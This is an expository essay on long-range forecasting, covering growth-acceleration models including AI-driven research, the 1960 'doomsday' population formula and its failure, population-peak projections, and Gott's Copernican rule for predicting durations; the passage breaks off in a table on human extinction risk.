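Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so Dyson's 200 years would shrink to less than six months. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson named machine intelligence at or above the human level as the likely cause. Econlib (2008) quotes him as saying that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and that the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months instead.

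Hanson tested his method by forecasting 20th-century growth using only data up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, forecast that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version forecast 22-fold growth because it put the change to industrial growth 40 years too late. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. The preferred version implies world growth of about 5.7% in 2020, when the industrial period was supposed to overtake the farming one, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

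The sample is also tiny. On this account, the growth rate has changed twice in human history, and Hanson took an earlier change from the growth of animal brains. His estimates for the next change ranged from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumed the periods had in common, and two of those dates had passed before he wrote.

### Roodman's explosion

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, takes a similar approach, with a single formula for the whole of history. It uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures are essentially population estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of them, joked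 that some were guesses.

Roodman's formula gives hyperbolic growth, the accelerating kind that led forecasters in 1960 to predict an infinite human population in 2026. He added random shocks, using the mathematics used to model share prices, and let each shock affect everything that followed. He fitted the formula to the data and ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

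The formula seems to fit the historical record very well, with most figures falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, though Roodman had fitted the formula to those same figures. Assuming the formula is right, the chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. When he started the simulations in 10,000 BCE instead, the median date of the explosion was 1527.

He then checked each figure against a forecast made only from earlier ones. If the formula were right, the 14 figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of their forecasts. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four latest figures, all since 1990, were at low percentiles. So the formula underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated it for the past three decades. His trend line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, up from $74 trillion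 in 2019. World growth has stayed near 3% since 2019, and getting back to the line would now take growth of about 17% a year for eleven years.

Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, but his best argument for taking the curve seriously comes from economic theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, output rises fourfold, because there is twice as much labor, capital and skill, and better technology gets twice as much out of them. The larger output pays for more investment, so in the next generation the inputs triple and output rises ninefold. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold. Standard models avoid this by making the convenient but hard-to-believe assumption that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever a society spends on research.

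The theory does not guarantee an explosion, though. When Roodman added exhaustible natural resources to the model, output shot upward and then collapsed. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a new version of the work, keeps the median explosion year of 2047 but does not choose between that forecast and the more usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman's main conclusion is that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

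### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

If growth sped up for thousands of years, something must have stopped it. Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman, gives the most useful explanation in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Once rich people began to have fewer children, that loop broke. A simple version of the models he discusses makes the point precisely. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. The growth rate of technology is

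*g* = *cL*/*A*^*β*

where *c* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *L* grows by *n* percent a year, *g* settles at *n*/*β*, which is steady growth. Faster growth requires the number of researchers to grow faster.

AI could make growth accelerate, because a richer economy can build more machines. If machines do the research, and an economy with twice the technology can run twice as many of them, then research labor *L* rises in proportion to technology *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(1−*β*), so it increases as technology improves whenever *β* is less than 1. Acceleration is easier if the economy also builds more factories, and harder if machines can't do some essential task.

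The philosopher David Thorstad thinks ideas get harder to find too quickly for this to work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he notes that the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while Moore's law continued to hold. He also cites falling research productivity in crop yields and in drug development, where a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also points out that a program can get at most ten times faster if only nine-tenths of its work can be sped up.

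His chip example is weaker than it looks. Transistor counts grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so an 18-fold fall in research productivity gives a *β* of about 0.2. By the rule above, chip research would speed up if machines did it. For the US economy as a whole, Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who also made the chip estimate, put *β* at about 3, which supports Thorstad. But he was mainly arguing against the narrower idea that self-improving machines will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people, and he said that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

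Since then the case for rapid improvement in AI itself has become stronger. In its July 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI judged it quite plausible that automating AI research would make AI systems much better very quickly, and found no bottleneck that was clearly strong enough to prevent it. Its doubts were about whether better AI would lead to particular technologies. It argued that even if advanced AI raised world output a hundredfold, output would be a poor guide to whether humans had spread to the stars, since measured growth could even fall while machines did all the work.

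This is a good objection to Dyson's whole method. Epoch AI would rather pick a technology, such as a self-copying interstellar probe, assume a number of AI workers with given abilities, and estimate how long they would take to build it. It had found only one public example of such work, by Damon Binder, who calculated that a simple solar power system built by robots could double in size in weeks.

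In forecasts, "explosive growth" usually means output rising by 20% to 30% a year or more. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson cites his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate that there is about a 50% chance AI will cause such growth by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. At 30% a year, the US economy would pass Dyson's threshold in about 20 years.

No such growth has appeared in the official figures yet. US output rose by 2.1% in 2025. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), but quarterly rates vary widely, and the rate in the last quarter of 2025 was 0.2%. Even a decade at 4.3% would only match the growth Dyson assumed. But a growth explosion that began with AI doing research would affect research before it affected output, so ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against one in the 2030s or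 2040s.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017) thinks the fastest growth may already be over. In *The future of growth*, he observes that world output grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and grows by about 3% now, although it has doubled three times in between. Earlier in history, three doublings had almost always brought faster growth. He treats a past peak only as a real possibility, and allows that Hanson's new period of growth could still arrive.

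### Why growth must slow eventually

Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) argues that the world economy cannot keep growing at today's rate of 2% a year for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms. Growth at that rate would multiply output by 10⁸⁶, and the galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. After roughly 8,100 years, each atom would have to support an economy as large as the whole world's is today.

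The usual objection is that value can grow without using more matter. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one, and there are far more ways to arrange atoms than there are atoms. Karnofsky responds in a follow-up on his blog, Cold Takes, by treating growth as an improvement in people's lives. Suppose there were one person for every atom in the galaxy, each having a perfect year. Another 1,200 years of 2% growth would require each person's year to become about 20 billion times better. It is hard to say what that would mean, though it is not a logical contradiction. In *The Most Important Century*, also on Cold Takes, he concludes that people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse rather than continued steady growth.

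The limit of one economy per atom barely affects Dyson's forecast, however, because it is more than 230 doublings away, and US output needs fewer than eight more to reach his threshold. Waste heat is a nearer limit. If the whole world economy grew by the factor the US still needs, and energy use grew in proportion, the heat would warm the Earth by about 2°C.

A shortage of new ideas could end growth much sooner than a shortage of atoms. In the formula for *g*, if the number of researchers stays constant, the time for technology to improve by a factor *F* is

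*t* = (*F*^*β* − 1)/(*βg*)

where *g* is the growth rate today. Take *g* as 1% a year. With a *β* of 0.2, as in chips, a tenfold improvement takes about 290 years, not much longer than the 230 it would take at a steady 1%. With a *β* of 3 it takes about 33,000 years.

A shrinking population is worse still, because technology levels off at a ceiling if the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage each year. World population growth peaked in 1968, the year Dyson published, and Roodman expects it to slow further or stop by 2100. With a *β* of 3 and researchers declining by 0.5% a year, technology never reaches twice its present level. Output would then shrink along with the number of workers, and the US economy would never reach a thousand times its 1968 size. Dyson's first voyage would never become affordable unless countries put a larger share of their people into research for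 a while or machines replaced the missing researchers.

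## The 1960 forecast that population would become infinite in 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, made the forecast in *Doomsday* (1960) by fitting a simple formula to two thousand years of population estimates. They did not literally expect an infinite number of people. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster, a physicist, wanted an attention-getting way to show that a population growing at an accelerating rate was headed for trouble. The formula stayed close to the real population for more than thirty years, then failed by an enormous margin.

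### People against nature

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans were different because they can communicate. People who cooperate stop playing against one another and become, in effect, a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should be better at that game, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people:

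growth rate = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*)

Here *N* is the population, and *a*₀ and *k* are constants to estimate from the record. The three engineers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onward, threw out those that seemed to be copies of one another, and found the constants that fitted best. The result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The exponent is so close to 1 that, for practical purposes, the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population.

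Growth of that kind reaches infinity at a finite date, for the following reason.

1. If yearly growth is proportional to the square of the population, then d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*, where *C* is a constant.
2. Now follow 1/*N* instead of *N*. By the chain rule, d(1/*N*)/d*t* = −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t* = −1/*C*.
3. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year. A line that falls steadily must reach zero at some date *T*, which gives 1/*N* = (*T* − *t*)/*C*.
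4. Turning this over gives *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*). As 1/*N* reaches zero, *N* becomes infinite.

On this curve the population doubles whenever the time left until *T* halves. With 66 years left in 1960, the next doubling takes 33 years, the one after that 16.5, and then about 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 66 years. The total time is also finite if the growth rate rises with any other positive power of the population, however small, because each doubling still takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. In exponential growth, the borderline case, every doubling takes the same time, so the population is finite at every date.

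The best-fitting date, 2026.87, falls on November 13, von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was 5.5 years, too wide to single out a day, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes the date as a joke.

### What a reader could have checked in 1960

Von Foerster and colleagues thought the forecast was safe because it went only 4% beyond their last observation. It was short in years, 68 compared with two thousand. But the world's population had doubled only four or five times in those two thousand years, and the forecast covered an infinite number of doublings.

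They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. Because doomsday had not happened, they could check these earlier forecasts only against their own, whereas a hindcast is checked against a known outcome. The results show that the estimate was settling down, but possibly around a wrong date.

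The margin of error was also too small because it allowed for scatter in the data but not for other curves that fit about as well. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive version of the model, shows that moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17 still fits the data reasonably well. Yakovenko cites later work in which dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all fitted the record up to 2000, with only modest changes in the exponent.

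A simple calculation would have shown that the formula had to fail by about 2009. The formula's growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 4% in 2002 and 5.5% in about 2009. The highest birth rates recorded for whole countries are around 55 a year per 1,000 people, so even a world in which nobody died could grow by only about 5.5% a year. Like the waste-heat limit on energy use, this gives only the latest possible date for the trend to end.

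### The demographers' objections

Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* describes a 1961 letter to *Science* in which Ansley Coale of Princeton wrote that most demographers had taken the paper as a joke and that the theory could not withstand scrutiny. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that births and deaths might be enough to explain a population of fruit flies but not a human one, and that if Coale was still confused, he should ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

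The insults reflected an old disagreement about method. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, traces it to the 1920s, when the biologist Raymond Pearl forecast populations by treating each as a single organism growing toward a limit. Alfred Lotka and Louis Dublin, statisticians at an insurance company, worked instead from birth and death rates at each age, and demographers adopted their approach. Pearl's method had already failed badly for world population. Time's *Flattened Population* reported his forecast that the population, then about 2.1 billion, would level off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later, but it passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s. Von Foerster and colleagues had also fitted a curve to population totals, though they assumed that crowding speeds growth rather than slowing it, so demographers had good reason to distrust their forecast.

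In 1962, von Foerster and colleagues continued the argument in a reply titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", according to Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. A projection works out what would follow from stated assumptions about births and deaths, and is wrong only if the arithmetic is. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which events can refute. Demographers usually publish projections, which protects them when fertility changes. The 1960 paper contained some of each. Its subtitle makes infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, but the text also includes the claim that "we can predict doomsday within approximately ten years". That claim is a forecast, and it deserves some credit because it could be proved wrong.

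### Three decades on schedule

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' mid-year population estimates. It also includes a constant-growth forecast, which starts from the true population in 1960 and applies the average growth rate of the 1950s (1.9% a year by the UN's current estimates).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Steady 1.9% growth (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
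| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

For a long time the formula's main error was that it underestimated the population. In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and found that it was. In 1987 Umpleby, a systems scientist who defended the formula, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in the same journal. He was right about the totals. The formula predicted 4 billion people in 1980 and 5 billion in 1989, but the world reached those totals in 1974 and 1987 (Quaker Earthcare Witness, 2021). In 1990 Umpleby described the dispute between natural scientists and demographers as a scientific revolution.

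The formula's forecast overtook the actual population in about 1994. It predicted 7 billion people in 2000 and 8 billion in 2003, but the world reached those totals in 2011 and 2022.

The formula's thirty years of good forecasts ruled out some rivals, including any S-curve with a ceiling as low as Pearl's. But they were no evidence for its distinctive claim that growth would keep speeding up, because steady growth matched the population at least as well in every row. Between 1960 and 1990 the formula's growth rate averaged 2.0% a year and the real one averaged 1.9%. However, the formula's rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, while the real rate climbed above 2% in the 1960s and then fell below 1.8%. When Umpleby found the population ahead of the formula's schedule, it was growing by about 1.8% a year, not the 2.5% the formula required. Checking the growth rate would have exposed the problem in the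 1970s, about twenty years before it showed in the totals.

Assuming a constant growth rate also gave wrong forecasts, though the error built up more slowly. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, calculated that the population would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at the rate of the time. He also mentioned people who thought it had already reached its limit at 4 billion. The UN now expects a little under 10 billion in 2050, which neither of these assumptions nor the 1960 formula would have given.

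### Why growth slowed

*Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (Lehman, Loberg and colleagues, 2021) plots the population growth rate against population size. For 12,000 years the growth rate tended to rise with population, as von Foerster and colleagues assumed, though it dropped sharply during the Black Death and the world wars. Since the mid-1960s it has fallen as the population has grown.

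The reason is that women began to have fewer children. They averaged about five each in the early 1960s and average a little over two now. Lehman and colleagues list several causes that came together at about that time. Medicine and sanitation helped more children survive, so parents needed fewer births. New contraceptives made it easier to have fewer. Women were taking jobs outside the home, and jobs increasingly required schooling, which led people to have children later. None of the larger countries where adults average fewer than seven years of schooling has fertility below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. All but one of those averaging more than 11 years do.

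Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the average family at just above two children. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Fertility has fallen to about that level mostly because of families' own decisions, although some governments, notably China's, used force.

Alarm about population growth may have helped to slow it. Merchant describes how that alarm brought money to family planning programs in poor countries, and the US government opened an office to support them in 1965. That was too late to have started the worldwide decline, but it could have hastened it. A forecast about people differs from one about the melting point of bismuth because people can read it and act on it.

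### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Nobody could have found the later fall in the world's growth rate in the 24 estimates, because the rate was still rising up to 1960. Lehman and colleagues point out that the formula also didn't allow population growth to stop accelerating, although on a finite planet it eventually had to.

The evidence was in the records of individual countries, which showed growth slowing in the United States and most of western Europe by the 1920s. Pearl thought these populations were nearing the limits of their food supply, but American growth slowed further in the 1930s, while the government was paying farmers to grow less. In the early 1940s demographers at Princeton turned the pattern into a general theory, the demographic transition. In this theory, modernization first lowers death rates, so the population grows quickly, and later leads people to want smaller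 families, which ends the growth. The theory predicted the right kind of break in the trend 20 years before it happened to the world as a whole.

It didn't supply a date, however, and the evidence of the 1950s was mixed. The postwar baby boom had contradicted demographers who expected the populations of rich countries to shrink. In many poorer countries, death rates were falling fast without the modernization that was supposed to bring birth rates down afterward. A careful forecaster in 1960 could therefore have expected fertility to fall well before 2026, but could not have known that the fall would start within a few years. The demographers' approach was a better guide than two thousand years of population totals because it was based on the causes of growth, which differed from country to country and were already changing in some.

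### Yakovenko's new peak

In 2025, Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the whole record using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and divided it into four periods.

| Period | Kind of growth | Where the curve leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | Never infinite |
| 3000 BCE–1700 | Faster than exponential | Infinite in 3130 |
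| 1700–2000 | Close to hyperbolic | Infinite in 2030 |
| After 2000 | Slowing | Peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the 1960 formula described about three centuries of population growth, not two millennia. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, half as many as Yakovenko's curve. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1690 with good data would have put doomsday in 3130, so Charlemagne and Elizabeth I could not have predicted the 2026 date as closely as von Foerster and colleagues supposed.

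For the years since 2000, Yakovenko changed the hyperbola so that it bends over instead of reaching infinity:

*N* = *C*/√((*T* − *t*)² + *τ*²)

He set *T* at 2030 and estimated *τ* at 32 years. Far from 2030, the extra term has little effect and the curve is nearly the old hyperbola. At 2030 the population peaks at *C*/*τ*, or about 8.2 billion. His explanation is that growth can't keep accelerating once it changes the world within a single human lifetime. The formula is symmetrical around the peak, so the predicted population falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

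This forecast already looks wrong. The UN's estimate for 2026 is above the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion, and the population is still growing by about 70 million a year. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but at that pace they would also have passed the maximum by 2026. For the population to peak in 2030, deaths would have to equal births by then, but there are now about 130 million births a year and a little over 60 million deaths. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late. That delay is tiny on the scale of human history, as he says, but large for a forecast made five years ahead. In February 2026, his web page, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, still presented the peak as imminent.

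Researchers also disagree about how many breaks the record contains. Lehman and colleagues fitted one accelerating curve from 10,000 BCE to the 1960s, with no break around 1700. *Global population*, a 2024 analysis, finds several breaks, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire. Ancient population figures are too rough to rule out any of these readings. Dividing the past into periods always improves the fit, but it doesn't help a forecaster tell when the current period will end.

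### How soon the population will peak

The UN, which projects births and deaths country by country, expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reported in July. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying, but a UN forecast suggests* (2026) attributes the expected decline to women having about one child fewer on average than in 1990.

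The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norick expect an earlier peak, of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news report 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that the world's fertility may have fallen below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history. They found fertility still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of leveling off in any of them. The UN assumes that fertility in many low-fertility countries will stop falling or recover a little. Recent data support the economists' view, but they too are extending a trend, which could end as unexpectedly as the last one.

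Even in their forecast, the population keeps growing for 30 years after fertility drops below replacement. The young adults of the next few decades have already been born, and there are so many of them that their children will outnumber the old people who die. This delay is the main reason to doubt a peak in 2030.

### Expansion with fewer people

Von Foerster and colleagues ended their paper with a joke about a recent proposal to relieve overpopulation through space travel. They thought it unfortunate that the travelers could get no permit to re-enter the Earth. The proposal was never practical, since the world was adding about 150,000 people a day and fewer than a thousand people have ever flown to space. But crowding remained a common reason for expecting space settlement, and O'Neill was among those who gave it. If the population peaks at 9 or 10 billion and then shrinks, that reason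 disappears.

A long decline could also affect whether people are able to go. If the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and fertility then stayed at 1.5 children per woman, below the replacement rate of 2.1, each generation would be about 29% smaller than the one before. The population would fall below a billion, Stross's minimum for an industrial civilization, in about 200 years. This calculation holds fertility constant for two centuries, so it deserves as much suspicion as the 1960 formula. Demographers have started to study the period in more detail. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections by Samir KC, a researcher at the Austrian institute, for 200 countries up to 2300.

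The slowdown in population growth matters less for forecasts that rely on machines. Alexander (2019) calls the slowdown a cancelled singularity and suggests that AI could restart the loop between population and ideas that Davidson described. Armstrong's self-copying probes would need few people.

Settlement by people is harder to separate from birth rates. The population of the American colonies doubled about every 25 years, largely because families were big, which is how a small group like the Mayflower's could grow into a large society. A space colony of 10,000 people with 1.5 children per woman would shrink to about 7,000 in a generation unless new settlers kept arriving. Growing without them would take larger families than almost any rich country has today. The main exception is Israel, where women have nearly three children on average, so prosperity alone does not rule out families of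 that size.

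## How long a thing has lasted as a guide to how long it will last

The forecasts of speed, energy, output and population all extended a curve through many measurements. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, proposed a method that needs only the age of the thing in question. He thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, as Caves (2000) recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott had come at no particular point in its history, so he reckoned there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. In that case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

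### Gott's rule

Gott's rule rests on an assumption he calls the Copernican principle, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the center of the universe. The assumption is that an observer should not expect to be in a special place or, in this case, at a special time.

1. Something lasts for a total time *T*, and its age when you see it is *A*. If you arrive at a random moment, *A* is equally likely to be any fraction of *T*.
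2. The remaining life is *R* = *T* − *A*. It is at least *Y* times the age exactly when *A* is no more than *T*/(1 + *Y*).
3. The chance of that is 1/(1 + *Y*), so

P(*R* ≥ *YA*) = 1/(1 + *Y*)

The probability that the remaining life is more than 39 times the age is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the probability that it is more than 1/39 of the age is 97.5%. So there is a 95% chance that the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the age, and a 50% chance that it is longer than the age.

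Human spaceflight began in April 1961, so it was 32 years old when Gott published the rule in 1993. Under the rule, it would then last between 10 months and 1,248 more years. It is now 65 years old, and the range is about 1.7 to 2,560 more years, with a median of about 65. By the same rule, it has about a 25% chance of lasting another 200 years, which is roughly how long the US economy would need to reach Dyson's threshold at its recent growth rate.

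### A colony on Mars by about 2051

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, treated these odds as a warning. Societies do abandon expensive projects, as when the Egyptians stopped building pyramids and China stopped sending fleets to Africa in the 15th century. If human spaceflight ended before anyone settled another planet, people would be stranded on Earth until something made them extinct. Gott urged governments to establish a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, the age of human spaceflight when he made the calculation. According to The Space Review's *Diversifying our planetary portfolio*, the *New York Times* reported the idea under the headline "A Survival Imperative For Space Colonization".

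His plan was itself an argument from past performance. Eight settlers would need 501 tons on the surface of Mars, made up of 50 tons each plus their transports and emergency return vehicles. In the previous 45 years, NASA had put about 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit, enough to land about 2,150 tons on Mars, so repeating that effort would be enough. With four children per couple, the eight settlers could grow to a population of 8,000 in 300 years.

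Tonnage is probably the easier part, since the colony would also need a working sealed habitat and, by Stross's estimate, hundreds of thousands of people rather than eight. Twenty of Gott's 45 years have passed, and nobody has flown to Mars.

In his warning, he also assumes that an end would be final. Crewed flights to the Moon stopped in 1972 and resumed in 2026. Portuguese ships reached India within 65 years after China gave up its voyages.

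### Planet number one

Gott used similar reasoning to estimate how far people will spread. He borrowed a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveler arrives in a strange town and the first tram he sees is number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1, there is a 50% chance the town has at least 200. Everyone so far has been born on planet number 1, so by the same formula the chance that people will ever be born on at least *n* planets is 1/*n*, which is 50% for two planets and one in a billion for a billion. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the paper that introduced the rule, concludes that humanity is unlikely to colonize the Galaxy.

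This would badly weaken the longtermist argument from large numbers. If the chance of inhabiting at least *n* planets is 1/*n*, up to a maximum of ten trillion, the expected number of inhabited planets is only about 30. At ten billion people each, that is 300 billion people, compared with the 10²⁰ expected from a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the Virgo Supercluster. But this conclusion depends entirely on the 1/*n* formula, which has an unstated premise.

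### The premise hidden in the rule

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, accepts that 1/(1 + *Y*) is the right probability for something whose age you do not know. In any large collection of things in progress, about half are in the first half of their lives. But a forecaster who uses the rule does know the age, and can leave out everything in the collection that is younger or older. What matters then is how long things that reach this age usually last. If *S*(*t*) is the probability that such a thing lasts at least a time *t*, the answer is

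P(*R* ≥ *YA*, given *A*) = *S*((1 + *Y*)*A*)/*S*(*A*)

This equals 1/(1 + *Y*) for every age only if *S*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that Gott's forecasts therefore depend on a particular prior, the probability distribution a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence. Under this prior, half of the things that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age.

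A small change to the prior can change the forecast a lot. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that under a similar rule of thumb, in which average remaining life is proportional to age, the probability density of total lifetimes must fall as a power of *T* greater than 2. Gott's prior falls as exactly the second power. If the power were 3, the median forecast for human spaceflight would drop from 65 more years to 27, and the top of the 95% range from 2,560 years to about 350. A forecaster cannot tell from the age of spaceflight which power to use.

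We often know enough to see that the rule is wrong. The first three examples below come from Caves, and the last came from a reader of Centauri Dreams in 2012.

| Case | Age | Forecast from Gott's rule | What we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman at her birthday party | 50 years | 33% chance of living past 150 | Nobody has lived past 122 |
| An excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 20% chance of lasting another hour | 5% chance, whatever its age |
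| A 30-minute timer | 20 minutes | 67% chance of running at least 10 more minutes | It will stop in exactly 10 minutes |
| Astronauts' footprints on the Moon | 42 years | 50% chance of vanishing within 42 years | They should last 10 to 100 million years |

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. For each of the six oldest, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so his expected profit was $3,000 in total. Gott declined, replying, "I don't do bets". All six dogs had died by 2008.

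### Gott's replies

Gott replied that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that his rule works for a random dog or for all 24 together. He also cited larger tests. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared, 40 had closed by 2007, all within the predicted range. Of the 313 world leaders in office that day, the rule's predictions were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided.

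These results confirm the part Caves never disputed. If that day was an ordinary one, about 95% of the leaders had to fall in the range, however long leaders usually last. The rule can have that overall success rate and still be badly wrong about particular ages. Gott noted that it does worse for very young and very old people than for the middle-aged. Human spaceflight is a single case of known age, so the rule could be badly wrong about it, as it could be about one particular dog.

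Gott's better reply is that forecasters should use other information when they have it. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper appeared, and Gott later made three forecasts of Clinton's remaining time in office.

| Basis of the forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Earlier presidents, plus the constitution | 226 to 2,796 days |

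Clinton left office 2,795 days after Gott's paper appeared. Records show how long presidents serve, but nobody has records of other civilizations' space programs, and Gott argued that a vague prior is the best available when records are missing. He meant that he did not know spaceflight's natural lifespan, not that it has none.

A thing's age is useful evidence of how long it will last when a forecaster can identify no relevant timescale. Gott cites an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. An astronaut who knows nothing else about geysers should expect one that has run for ten years to outlast one that has run for ten minutes. Caves agrees that this rule is the best guide in such cases.

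The disagreement about spaceflight is over how much we know about it, and we know much more about the next few years than about the coming centuries. The United States, Russia and China all launch crews, and stopping all three would probably take a war or a comparable disaster, so the rule's 2.5% chance that human spaceflight ends within 20 months looks too high. Over centuries, a very wide range for how long it will last is reasonable, but so are several other wide ranges.

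A forecaster of space settlement also has to choose which duration to use, and the rule does not determine that choice. People have lived in orbit without a break since November 2000, and applying the rule to that streak predicts that it will last another 8 months to about 1,000 years. Applying it to the human habit of moving to new places, which is at least 60,000 years old, gives a range of about 1,500 years to 2.3 million years.

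The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected on Centauri Dreams that someone using this argument around 1960 would have concluded that the space program would not last into the 1970s. That overstates the problem, but human spaceflight has already lasted longer than the upper limit of the 95% range that anyone applying the rule before December 1962 would have got. Gott can answer that some observers will always fall in the first fortieth of a thing's life. He said he would not use the rule at a wedding, because guests know they are seeing the beginning of the marriage. If people do settle space, 2026 will also have been near the beginning, but whether they will is what the forecast was supposed to find out.

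### How long humanity has survived

Every forecast of human expansion assumes that humanity survives long enough to expand. Gott's rule, applied to a species 200,000 years old, gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the same record only to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes.

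If the risk of extinction has been constant at a rate *μ* per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of one in 100 million, surviving 200,000 years is almost certain. At one in 87,000 the probability is about one in ten, and at one in 14,000 it is about one in a million. A longer record of survival would be evidence against lower rates as well.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival 10 times less likely | Yearly risk that makes it a million times less likely |
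|---|---|---|---|
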